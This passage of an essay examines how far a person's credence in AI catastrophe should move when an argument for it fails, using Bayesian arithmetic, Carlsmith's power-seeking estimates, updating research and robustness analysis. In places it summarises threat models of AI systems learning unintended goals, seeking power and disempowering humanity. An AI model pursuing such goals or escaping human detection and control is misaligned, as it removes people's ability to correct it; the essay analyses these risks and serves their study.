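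### Arguments that need no misalignment

Adamczewski also describes three dangers that don't involve misalignment. People might misuse AI, AI might make war between great powers more likely, and competition might erode what people value. Someone who starts arguing from one of these dangers has replaced Bostrom's argument if they have given it up, but has only added a second argument if they still hold it.

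Adamczewski judges that these other risks are rarely existential in scale. If he is right, someone who used to expect extinction from a misaligned AI and now expects a war may have changed the event they are predicting as well as the argument for it. On his reading, even Christiano and Grace seem undecided about whether to call the harms they describe "existential". The list of premises should therefore end with a full statement of the conclusion.

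The check on the failed premise is useful here because new arguments can depend on old premises in ways that are easy to miss. A commenter on Adamczewski's analysis pointed out that worries about an arms race, which look like a newer concern, depend on people expecting a sudden jump in capabilities, since otherwise moving first would bring little advantage. The argument could still hold without an actual jump, because governments might race towards one that never comes. But if Ruth is convinced that no jump is coming, and thinks governments will realise this too, she can't base her argument on a race to achieve one.

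The same commenter noted that one early concern, whether an AI system would keep its values as it modified itself, never depended on sudden growth. So Adamczewski slightly oversimplifies the contrast between early and recent arguments.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace the human work these depend on. Governments and companies now have to give some weight to human interests because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think that losing this leverage could permanently disempower humanity, even if no AI system seizes power. This argument replaces the one in *Superintelligence*, since it does not depend on a sudden jump in AI capability or on a system turning against its makers. It is closer to a refinement of the older worry about competition,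 because it explains how human values would lose ground and restores the existential conclusion that Adamczewski found missing.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power artificial superintelligence would give people, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He says the point isn't new, so someone who already accepted the argument from misuse would only be changing emphasis by following him. But someone who adopted his argument after they stopped fearing rogue AI would be replacing their original argument.

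### The dispute over inner alignment

An exchange between ofer and the sceptic shows how much the wording of a premise can affect whether an argument counts as replaced or revised. The sceptic had argued that researchers would have refined the old arguments if they were sound, but that many of the later ones seemed very new. Ofer asked him to imagine a researcher, Alice, who writes about a problem that Bostrom did not discuss, such as inner alignment. Ofer couldn't see why Alice's work would be evidence that Bostrom's arguments were unsound.

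Developers train an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it to score better. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a scoring rule that rewards what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the system to pursue what the rule rewards, since it might instead learn another goal that happened to score well during training. Ngo illustrates a general version of the inner problem with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who mostly want other things.

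The sceptic called inner alignment a refinement. He thought the old worry was that a powerful system's goals would not match ours, and that researchers had now split this mismatch into two levels. Ofer called inner alignment a separate problem, because a developer could solve the mismatch at either level and still fail at the other.

They were both right, given how each stated Bostrom's premise. If the premise is "a powerful AI system will have goals that differ from ours", then inner and outer alignment are two ways for it to be true, and distinguishing them is a refinement. If the premise is "we can't write down what we want", inner alignment is an addition, because it is a problem even for developers who can write that down perfectly. Alice hasn't replaced her argument in either case. She would have replaced it only if she had first argued that nobody could specify human values, then given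 that up and argued from inner alignment instead. Some critics accuse real people of doing this.

People can show others how to interpret a later change of argument by saying in advance how much their risk estimate depends on an argument. A researcher in another online debate did this when accused of offering an argument that was not the real reason for their concern. The researcher named inner and outer alignment as their two main worries, and said that if inner alignment stopped being a problem, they would still be worried, but with a "significant dent" in their risk estimate.

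After conceding that inner alignment was a refinement, the sceptic needed a better example and chose Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. He thought the half about AI systems that seek influence resembled Bostrom's picture, but the half in which humanity goes out "with a whimper" did not. A single essay can therefore contain both a revision of the old argument and something close to a replacement for it, so a reader who says only that Christiano convinced her hasn't told us which she accepts.

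### When a field changes its arguments

Most of the steps so far compare what one person wrote with what someone else wrote later, but the test applies only when the same person held both arguments.

Ngo faced this problem when he defended his claim that changing reasons are a warning sign. Asked what had changed, he listed several shifts over the previous decade. People worried more about whether an AI system would adopt the goals its makers intended. They put less weight on self-improvement and more on larger amounts of computing hardware, and more of them expected gradual progress. Several had also attacked the argument that any rational AI would relentlessly maximise something. Ngo, who described himself as a newcomer with a limited view of the field's history, then offered three explanations:

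- The original proponents still believed their arguments, but those arguments had attracted newcomers who disagreed with them and came up with others.
- Some of the original proponents had changed their minds significantly.
- Critics had misread the original proponents, or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, so only the emphasis had changed.

He would have been surprised if any one of these explanations accounted for most of the shift. The test applies to people only under the second explanation, because under the other two the original proponents still hold their arguments.

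Ngo nevertheless thought that the first two explanations were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai disagreed, arguing that any important field will have some newcomers with new views and some people who change their minds, so these are evidence against its importance only if there are more of them than one would expect in such a field. He accepted that the changes were real but thought there were no more than he would expect. Ngo answered that the expected number was "not a special point". He had discovered more shifts than he had thought there were, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Dai then realised that he had misread Ngo, and agreed that someone who discovers more changes than they had thought there were should become less confident.

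Dai and Ngo could both be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an important field has a 30% chance of going through two big shifts in a decade and a 30% chance of going through four. For an unimportant field, the chances are 5% and 20%. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a field is important should become 86% confident if he believes it went through two shifts, then drop to 60% when he learns there were four. Four shifts are ordinary for an important field, as Dai said, but discovering them should still make this person less confident, as Ngo said.

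The sceptic took a harder line than Ngo in the discussion with ofer. Daniel Filan had suggested that much of the shift came from different people writing, with few of them changing their minds. The sceptic replied that this still counted against the old arguments, because newcomers who found them convincing would have used them. That reply has some merit, but writers also have little reason to repeat what Bostrom has already said at book length, so publishing a new argument is weak evidence that its author rejects the old one. One reader of Adamczewski's analysis suggested that the boundary of the group had moved, since plenty of people in 2010 must have thought that the main risk was bad people using AI, and they are now "inside the fence".

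Adamczewski complained that it isn't always clear which argument motivates whom, and he ended his abstract by calling for people to state which arguments motivate them. Without that information, his analysis can show that the field's public case changed, but not that any particular person kept a credence after giving up the argument for it.

### The core that old and new arguments share

Ruth may object that counting premises misses what she really believed. Sammy Martin raised a similar objection in response to Garfinkel's 2020 interview. He defended three abstract claims behind the classic arguments: an AI system can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, many different goals would give it reason to seek power, and progress will eventually be very fast. Martin thought these claims were correct but that people had applied them too literally, for example by assuming that fast progress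 must happen suddenly in one particular system. He compared the years since the classic arguments to the early development of a science, when researchers add detail to a vague picture. If he is right, many of the arguments that seem to have been replaced were only revised.

Garfinkel agreed with part of this. He accepted the usual claims about goals and power, but thought people were wrong to treat them as nearly enough to establish a high risk. He would not say the same about speed. If growth is unlikely to be sudden, extreme and concentrated in one place, then the classic arguments relied on a mistaken premise, which is a more serious flaw than being incomplete.

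Garfinkel also gave his own account of what Bostrom's and Christiano's arguments share. It would be bad to build AI systems that are more powerful than people and have different goals, because nobody could stop them, and it might be hard to rule out subtle but extremely important differences in goals. This shared core does not include the sudden jump. Garfinkel did not know whether anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument that works, but he expected to keep feeling that there was something to it even if the newer arguments also had major problems.

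Suppose Ruth says that this core was her basis all along, and that the leap and the competition were just two ways of spelling it out. That would explain why she is still worried, but it would explain why she still says 30% only if the core were specific enough to favour 30% over 3%. The core seems too vague for that, because it consists mostly of an "if" and a "might be hard".

The same gap is easier to see in an even more general argument. Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* reduces the threat to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four main ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, the systems' goals could keep them from destroying us, or people could reliably detect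 and disable dangerous systems.

Anyone can accept this structure and put in their own numbers. If each way of surviving has a 10% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%, and at 80% it is under 0.2%. Ruth's 30% estimate corresponds to about a 26% chance for each, but the two premises don't imply that figure. In 2014 the leap gave her a reason to be pessimistic about the last way of surviving, because people would struggle to detect and disable a system that got far ahead of them within days. Without the leap she needs a reason that the core doesn't provide.

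Garfinkel's record also supports this. His credence fell sharply when he gave up the classic arguments, even though he still saw some merit in their core.

The core also leaves out Ruth's 2026 argument, since an AI system that helps a small group design a pandemic need not have goals that differ from theirs. She could widen the core to include the pandemic by using the last of Ngo's six arguments. Its weak version is little more than the claim that AGI will have a very large impact on the world and that people may be able to influence it for the better. A reader of Adamczewski's analysis said that much the same thought motivated him most. It is a decent reason to work on AI safety, but someone with a p(doom) of 1% could accept it too.

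## Calculating how far the credence should have moved

Ruth gave up her argument about the leap some time before 2020. How far her 30% should have fallen depends on how much the argument contributed to it. She should have dropped most of the 30% if the argument was her whole case, but if it was one reason among ten, the drop might have been too small for an onlooker to notice.

### One argument

Let D stand for the catastrophe and A for the claim that an argument depends on, such as the claim that AI capabilities will jump. Anyone's credence in D is an average of two figures, weighted by how likely they think A is:

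P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A) + P(not A) × P(D | not A)

Suppose someone gives A an 80% chance, and thinks catastrophe has a 60% chance if A is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Her credence is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. If she finds out that A is false, only the last figure still applies, and she should say 10%. If she merely comes to doubt A, and lowers it from 80% to 40%, she should say 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%. As long as the two conditional figures stay the same, the change is:

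change in P(D) = change in P(A) × (P(D | A) − P(D | not A))

In the second case that is −0.4 × 0.5, a fall of 20 points. The fall should be smaller for someone who never thought a jump likely. If she lowers the probability of a jump from 30% to 5%, with the same conditional figures, her credence should fall from 25% to 12.5%.

Ruth's 30% could come from an even chance of a leap, with catastrophe at 50% if the leap happens and 10% if it doesn't. In that case she should have dropped to 10% when the argument failed. For her to stay at 30% based on what she believed in 2014, P(D | not A) must already have been 30%. But then P(D | A) must also have been 30% for the average to be 30%. The leap therefore made no difference to her estimate, and she was only describing one way the catastrophe might happen. As with the engineer's two factors, it helps to have P(D | not A) on record from before the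 argument failed.

Many arguments have several premises that must all hold. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one with six. The first is that by 2070 people will be able to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them. The others run through to the claim that humanity's losing power to such systems would be an existential catastrophe. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplied:

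0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Halving any one of these figures halves the total. If a premise is false, the product is zero, but his credence should stay above zero because, as he points out, power-seeking AI could still cause a catastrophe in ways that don't fit all six premises. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for those. So if he learned that at least one premise was false, his credence should fall from 6% or 7% to 1% or 2%. That fits his remark that he would then feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century.

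### Several routes to catastrophe

One of Ruth's possible replies was that she had independent reasons from the start. Suppose there are three routes to catastrophe, each with a 20% chance regardless of what happens on the others. The chance of escaping all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 48.8%. If she finds that one route is closed, the chance of escape rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and her credence should fall to 36%.

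The credence falls by 12.8 points, although the route had a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe, because in some of those futures another route would have led to one anyway. In general, closing a route with probability q lowers the credence by q × (1 − P), where P is the credence that remains. This is always less than q, and it is zero only if catastrophe is certain without that route.

The expected change in credence can still be too small to show up in a rounded estimate. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 6.6% chance each give a total of 49.5%, and removing one lowers the total to 45.9%. Someone who rounds to the nearest 10% would say 50% both times, so her unchanged answer wouldn't be evidence either way about whether she reasoned from the conclusion.

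Ruth has given only three arguments. If the leap, competition and misuse were equal and independent routes to catastrophe in 2014, each needed a probability of about 11.2% to make a total of 30%. Losing the first route should have lowered her estimate to 21%, and losing the second should have lowered it to 11%. Even rounded to the nearest 10%, her estimates should have been 30%, then 20%, then 10%. Rounding would hide the loss of two equal routes only if she had started with at least eleven. The leap was the argument she chose to give people in 2014, so it presumably contributed more than an equal share.

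### Several pieces of evidence for one claim

Reasons can also be independent as pieces of evidence. A route is a way for the catastrophe to happen, whereas a piece of evidence is a reason to expect it, whatever the route. Evidence combines differently from routes, and the simplest way to calculate its combined effect is with odds.

Imagine Yudkowsky's auction with ten boxes instead of two, one of which holds a diamond. Before anyone looks closely, the odds that a given box holds the diamond are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The box has three signs on it, each with a likelihood ratio of three, meaning it is three times as likely to appear on a box with a diamond as on an empty one. If the signs are independent, each multiplies the odds by three, so the odds become 27 to 9, or 75%. If someone then discovers that a prankster added one of the signs to boxes at random, the odds fall to 9 to 9,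 or 50%.

A discredited sign no longer counts as evidence for the diamond, but it doesn't count as evidence against it either. If the sign turned out to be three times as common on *empty* boxes, it would count against the diamond, and the odds would be 3 to 9, or 25%. Similarly, finding a hole in an argument for AI catastrophe removes the argument's support, but finding out that the facts are evidence against catastrophe should lower the credence further.

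Losing a likelihood ratio of three has very different effects on credences of different sizes:

| Credence before | Credence after | Fall in percentage points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.7 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 3.6% | 6.4 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 12.5% | 17.5 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 25% | 25 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 50% | 25 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 75% | 15 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 97.1% | 1.9 | 1.10 |

The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Dividing the odds by three always subtracts 1.10 from the log-odds, so the same loss produces the same change from any starting credence. Measuring in percentage points can make the person at 50% seem open-minded and the person at 99% seem stubborn, even though they responded to the same loss in the same way.

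The table applies to sceptics in the same way. Suppose a sceptic at 1% gives up an argument for *safety* that had a likelihood ratio of three. His odds of catastrophe rise from 1:99 to 3:99, so his estimate should now be about 3%. That is only two percentage points higher, but about three times his earlier estimate.

But an extreme credence doesn't automatically excuse someone from changing it. To get from 10% to 99%, the odds have to rise by a factor of 891. About six independent arguments that each triple the odds would do it, and someone with six can lose one and barely change her answer. If a single argument supplied the whole increase, losing it should return her to 10%. A person who changes her main argument every few years but always stays at 99% is in effect claiming to have many other arguments.

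### When arguments overlap

The calculations so far assumed independence, which arguments about AI rarely have. Suppose instead that none of the three routes can happen unless governments fail to restrain AI, which has a 50% chance. If governments fail, each route has a 40% chance, independently of the others, so each still has a 20% chance overall. The total is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 39.2%, which is lower than the 48.8% for independent routes because the routes are now more likely to occur together.

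How far her credence should fall when one route closes depends on what she learns. If she finds a mistake in the reasoning behind that route alone, her opinion of governments stays the same, and her credence should fall to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 32%. That is a fall of about 7 points instead of 13. If she learns only that the route won't lead to catastrophe, but not why, one possible reason is that governments will restrain AI, so she should lower the chance that they fail from 50% to 37.5%. Her credence then becomes 0.375 × 0.64, or 24%, a fall of about 15 points. If she learns that governments will certainly restrain AI, all three routes close and her credence should fall to zero.

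Ruth gave up her second argument, about competition, because she came to think governments would stop the handover of decisions in time. Governments able to do that might also stop a small group from designing a pandemic, so the same news should have weakened her third argument. She could answer that watching a few large companies is much easier than watching thousands of people with laptops. That seems right, but it only means the third argument should have weakened by less.

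Pieces of evidence can also overlap. Suppose the three signs on the box are the opinions of three experts, two of whom formed theirs by reading the same book and believing it. Those two opinions count as one sign, so the odds are 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, or 50%. Dropping one of the two changes nothing, but discrediting the book removes both and leaves 25%. Someone who had counted all three separately and reached 75% should come down to 50% when she learns that two of the experts relied on the same book, even though nobody has refuted any of the opinions. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own estimate. The people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, who were "heavily selected for being concerned", and he expected this to distort his thinking in ways he couldn't fully correct.

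Positive correlation between an argument's premises makes it more likely that all of them are true. Two premises that each have a 50% chance have a 25% chance of both being true if they are independent, and a 50% chance if they are always true or false together. Carlsmith thought people might treat premises as less correlated than they are, because it is hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Someone who notices that she has made this mistake should raise her estimate, even if she has found no new argument.

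### Bad news that balances good news

A credence can also stay the same because two changes cancel. Suppose Ruth gives up an argument for catastrophe that had a likelihood ratio of three, and her credence falls from 30% to 12.5%. If she then gets bad news with the same likelihood ratio, her credence returns to 30%. She has responded reasonably to both changes, but her starting and final estimates match those of someone who ignored them.

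We can at least calculate how much bad news she would have needed to stay at 50%. Suppose the person whose credence was 50%, with 60% if A is true and 10% if it is false, lowers her confidence in A from 80% to 40%. Even if she became certain that A would lead to catastrophe, her total would only be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%. To stay at 50%, she also has to think that catastrophe without A is more likely than she previously thought. If P(D | A) stays at 60%, P(D | not A) has to rise from 10% to about 43%. If A turns out to be false, it has to rise to 50%. A newly found argument might justify some of that increase, but a vague feeling that things have got worse elsewhere probably doesn't justify 40 percentage points.

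A single cancellation is plausible. Suppose that whenever Ruth loses an argument she also gets some bad news, and that each could change her odds by a factor of 2, 3, 4 or 5, independently and with equal probability. The factors match in 4 of the 16 combinations, so her credence returns to exactly 30% a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening at both of her changes of argument is 1 in 16, and at five changes it would be 1 in 1,024. If she rounds to the nearest 10%, she would still say 30% after both changes about 15% of the time. On these invented numbers, Ruth's record is mildly surprising, and someone whose estimate stayed the same through five changes would have much more to explain.

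The gain and the loss can come from the same event. The engineer who stayed at 10% while AGI came to look nearer and easier to control may have learned both from watching the same AI systems. That would explain why the two changes arrived together and had opposite effects, but not why they were the same size.

### How much a credence should move over time

So far we have assumed that we know what the person lost. Often we have only a series of estimates, but probability theory still puts some limits on what that series should look like.

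Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) is a good guide to these limits. The basic rule is that today's credence should equal the average of the credences you might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its probability. This restates the formula from the start of the section. The person at 50% has an 80% chance of learning that A is true, which would raise her credence 10 points to 60%, and a 20% chance of learning that it is false, which would lower her credence 40 points to 10%. The average change is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. If she expected her credence to rise on average, she would already have a reason to raise it now.

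Carlsmith thinks this is compatible with being able to predict which way your credence will move, though people often assume it isn't. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won should be 99% sure that her credence will rise when she opens the newspaper. The rise would be one point and the fall 99 points, but the fall is 99 times less likely, so the expected change is zero.

An example he credits to Katja Grace shows why this matters for people with low estimates. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile ahead, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. You should expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and become more worried, but your credence that you will die will only rise to 10%. Sceptics who think AGI is likely and carries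 a small risk may be in the same position. They can reasonably expect to become a bit more worried as AGI gets closer, but they can't expect to go from 8% to 50%.

The chance you give to your credence later being x times as high should be at most 1 in x. If you gave a 60% chance to its doubling, the average of your future credences would be at least 1.2 times your present one, when the two should be equal. So a person at 1% should think it at most 10% likely that she will ever reach 10%. By the same reasoning, people nearly certain of doom should be just as confident that they will never become much more hopeful.

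The average change is zero, but the average *size* of the change is not. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) calculated how large it should be. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is therefore largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

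The proof takes only a few lines. If a credence goes from p to q, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

On average q equals p, so the right-hand side is zero on average, and therefore so is the left.

The equality holds for the person at 50%. Her expected movement is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4², or 0.04. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 and will be 0.24 if she goes to 60% or 0.09 if she goes to 10%. The expected value is 0.21, so the expected fall is also 0.04. In the 2019 working version of the article, Augenblick and Rabin use the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. The chance starts at 25%, and total movement is either 1/16 or 5/16, with equal probability. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

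With one more assumption, this gives a rough idea of how much Ruth's credence should have moved. At 30% her uncertainty is 0.21, and all of it will have gone by 2100, when the question will be settled. If she expected it to fall by the same amount each year, the first 12 of the 86 years should account for about 0.029. The square root of that is 0.17, so a typical change between 2014 and 2026 would be about 17 points in either direction. If she expected most of the information to come late, and only a fiftieth of the uncertainty to go by 2026, a typical change would be six or seven points. People on both sides of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration seem to have expected something closer to this second pattern, since they thought the answer to one of their best short-term questions would barely reduce their disagreement.

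### Why one quiet record proves so little

A rational person's credence can easily move much less than expected. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a politician wins an election unless he makes a gaffe. Suppose there are 100 days left, with a small and constant chance of a gaffe each day and a 50% chance that he gets through all of them without one. If he does, an observer's credence that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in steps of less than one percentage point. The squares of those steps add up to about 0.003, roughly a hundredth of the expected 0.25. If he makes a gaffe, her credence drops suddenly to zero, and these large drops bring the average up to 0.25. The small total alone can't show that the observer reasoned badly, because she had an even chance of producing it while doing everything right.

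An entirely fixed credence is even harder to catch. If Ruth says 30% every year, her movement is zero. Her uncertainty stays at 0.3 × 0.7, so her fall in uncertainty is also zero, and the two match exactly. She would even pass on average if she said 30% until the last day of 2099 and then learned the answer. Augenblick and Rabin's method can catch someone who becomes confident without much movement, or who moves a great deal without becoming more confident. They designed it to work without any knowledge of what the person learned, so it leaves out the evidence against Ruth, which is that she told everyone she had changed her mind about the leap.

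Large numbers of records are more revealing. If 200 questions all start at 50% and are eventually answered, total movement should average 50, and Augenblick and Rabin show that it will lie between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. With only 20 such questions, their bound gives no minimum. These limits are deliberately cautious, but Ruth has only one question, and it won't be answered for decades unless a catastrophe happens first.

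Augenblick and Rabin studied forecasts that more than three thousand people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved about 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so revising a lot seems to be a fairly stable trait. Some people may have a similarly stable tendency to revise unusually little.

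Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A decisive refutation of your main argument is strong evidence, so we should expect even ordinary people with no attachment to the conclusion to move their estimates less than the formulas require. That might excuse Ruth for going from 30% to 20% when she should have gone to 10%, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who doesn't move at all.

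### Carlsmith's revised estimate

Carlsmith's own estimate is a good example of a change that anyone can inspect. He published the 5% estimate in April 2021, specifying the event, a deadline of 2070 and a figure for each premise. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He left the old figures and the reasons for them in place.

Going from 5% to 10% is a smaller change than it sounds. The odds rise from 1 to 19 to 1 to 9, a factor of about 2.1, and one new argument with a likelihood ratio of three would move them further. The change is also close to the ordinary variation in Carlsmith's estimate. In a footnote to the original report, he said that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. If his credence swung from one end of that range to the other, each swing would add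 0.0081 to his total movement. Someone at 5% should expect total movement of only 0.0475 before learning the answer, and six swings would exceed that. This is a reason to compare considered estimates made well apart in time, and to ignore those that reflect a passing mood.

He raised the estimate because he had noticed a conflict between his own figures, as he explained in the 2023 essay, and not because an argument had failed or a new one had appeared. He had put the chance that people could build the relevant AI systems by 2070 at 65%, so an overall risk of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems came. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If he kept the 65%, his new total implies a conditional risk of more than 15%.

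By the 1 in x rule, he should have been less than 50% confident in 2021 that his estimate would ever double, but it doubled within about a year. He asks whether he saw enough worrying evidence in that time to justify the change, and answers "maybe". If he was instead wrong the first time, he thinks it best to "just say oops". He thinks embarrassment, tribalism and status do more than loyalty to old probabilities to stop people from changing their minds, and he asks readers not to make fun of those who change theirs.

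His record is almost the reverse of Ruth's, because he changed his estimate but kept his argument. In the report he agrees that some arguments for AI risk have drifted, but says that the basic thrust of his own, which is close to the core that Garfinkel described, has stayed pretty constant.

The 2022 note gives a new total but no new figures for the six premises, so readers can't check which of them changed. Carlsmith later left Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he wrote the report, to join Anthropic. He said then that AI has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline, and "double-digit" covers anything from 10% to 99%, so his statement doesn't show whether his estimate has changed since 2022.

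## Weighing an argument adopted after the old one failed

If Ruth's argument about the leap had a likelihood ratio of three, losing it should have lowered her estimate from 30% to 12.5%, but an equally strong argument about competition could then have raised it back to 30%. Whether the new argument is that strong depends partly on how she found it.

The argument also has to be new to her. If Ruth already believed in 2014 that competition was dangerous, that belief was part of her 30%, and she can't count it again to replace the failed argument about the leap. It can raise her estimate only if she hadn't thought of it or had underrated it, and then she should be able to tell us what she learned.

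### How searching weakens an argument

Suppose an unsound argument for catastrophe has a 10% chance of looking sound to Ruth. For simplicity, suppose also that every such argument is unsound if no catastrophe is coming, and that each has a 30% chance of looking sound to her if one is. If she comes across an argument by chance, perhaps in an economics article she was reading for another reason, and it looks sound, the likelihood ratio is three and she can raise her estimate back to 30%.

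Suppose instead that she searches for a replacement, trying twenty independent candidates and keeping one that looks sound. If all twenty are unsound, the chance that at least one looks sound to her is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If a catastrophe is coming, the chance is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.14, so her estimate should rise from 12.5% to 14%, even if the argument she keeps is word for word the same as the one in the economics article.

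She could give us much better evidence by reporting on all twenty. If six of them looked sound, the likelihood ratio would be about 22 to 1 in favour of catastrophe. If two did, it would be about 10 to 1 against, because we'd expect two of twenty unsound arguments to look sound. But most people try one argument at a time, stop when they are satisfied, and don't remember how many they rejected. In this example, if five arguments fail and the sixth looks sound, the six results together are slight evidence *against* catastrophe.

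Ruth does not have to search for arguments herself. If she has forty colleagues who worry about AI, and each passes on the best argument they have heard, she will hear forty arguments that seem good. A sceptic who works at an AI company may hear arguments that AI is safe in the same way.

Arguments from critics suffer less from this problem, since the critics were looking for arguments against her conclusion. Someone who attacks the leap by describing gradual progress among many rival companies may unintentionally give Ruth her argument about competition. She should still be careful about how she picked it out, because reading twenty critics to find something she could use would be the same kind of search.

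This matters less when people can check an argument thoroughly. If Ruth missed the flaw in only one unsound argument in a thousand, trying twenty unsound arguments would give her only a 2% chance of accepting any of them. Arguments about AI catastrophe are much harder to check, so it would help if she showed the new one to somebody who rejects its conclusion.

### When agreement between methods counts

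Ruth might answer that how she found any one argument hardly matters, because she reached 30% by three different arguments. This is an appeal to robustness, and much of the literature on robustness is about biology.

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) deals with systems so complicated that a faithful model might need a hundred simultaneous equations, which nobody could solve. Biologists therefore use simplified models that they know are false. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one simplification.

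Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates the method with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is

predators / prey = rb / m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and the prey gain ground. This model also implies that the two populations will rise and fall for ever. If we add a limit on how many prey the environment can support, the endless cycles disappear, but the pesticide still favours the prey. Only the result about the pesticide is robust.

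Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. Since Levins's models are all false, the objection leaves it unclear why their agreement should be evidence of anything. Levins replied that observation is still used, first to choose the models' shared core and later to test what follows from it. Weisberg grants the objection for an arbitrary set of models, but thinks robustness analysis can establish a conditional claim, such as that if a predator and its prey control each other in a certain way, a general pesticide will favour the prey. Biologists then have to find out whether real populations control each other that way.

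Philosophers still disagree about this. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen proposes that a modeller who derives a result without some assumption should become more confident that the shared core produces it. He accepts that this isn't yet empirical support for the result, which requires evidence that bears on the core.

Agreement between real observations is easier to interpret than agreement between models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, discusses the jittery motion of pollen grains in water, which the botanist Robert Brown observed in 1827. One explanation was that pollen had a sexual drive. That explanation failed when inorganic particles moved in the same way, and Einstein's later explanation, that water molecules were knocking the grains about, became more credible. On this account, a further observation is valuable because it rules out a rival explanation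 of the earlier ones. Harris doubts that the account covers many cases in which models agree, because the truth of a result doesn't explain why the models produce it unless we also assume that they are good enough to detect it.

The same question arises about Ruth. Her arguments may all lead to 30% because 30% is about right, or because she knew which answer she wanted. Another argument of her own can't rule out the second explanation, however different its subject, but an argument from someone who had never heard her figure might.

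Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, shows how much independence matters. When any one of several independent arguments is enough to support a conclusion, each extra argument makes it less likely that they all fail. If three arguments each have a 40% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 6.4% if they are independent, but 40% if they depend on the same doubtful assumption and always fail together.

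Wimsatt's main example of false robustness comes from a dispute about group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. Twelve mathematical models seemed to show that it rarely matters. But when the biologist Michael Wade experimented on flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm selection between individuals. Wade then identified five common assumptions in the models, all unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection, so a shared wish for the answer can't explain the bias. Wimsatt attributes it to their shared habits of simplification.

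Ruth's case for robustness has a further weakness. Levins's models can all be false and still support a result, because their errors are in the simplifications and the result comes from the assumption they share. Ruth's first argument failed in a part its conclusion depended on, since without the leap it gave little reason to expect a disaster. She then relied on competition until that failed too. She never had three working arguments at once, so she can't count the two she has given up as further support for her conclusion.

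### What Kelvin's arguments had in common

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, held three arguments for a young Earth at the same time. England, Molnar and Richter (2007) recall in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* that for over 50 years he kept to an age that almost all geologists thought far too low. Their article *Kelvin, Perry and the age of the earth* gives his initial range as 24 million to 400 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

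His best-known argument was about cooling. The ground gets hotter with depth, and in a solid ball that starts hot and loses heat by conduction, this increase becomes gentler as the ball ages. The age is approximately

t = T² / (πκG²)

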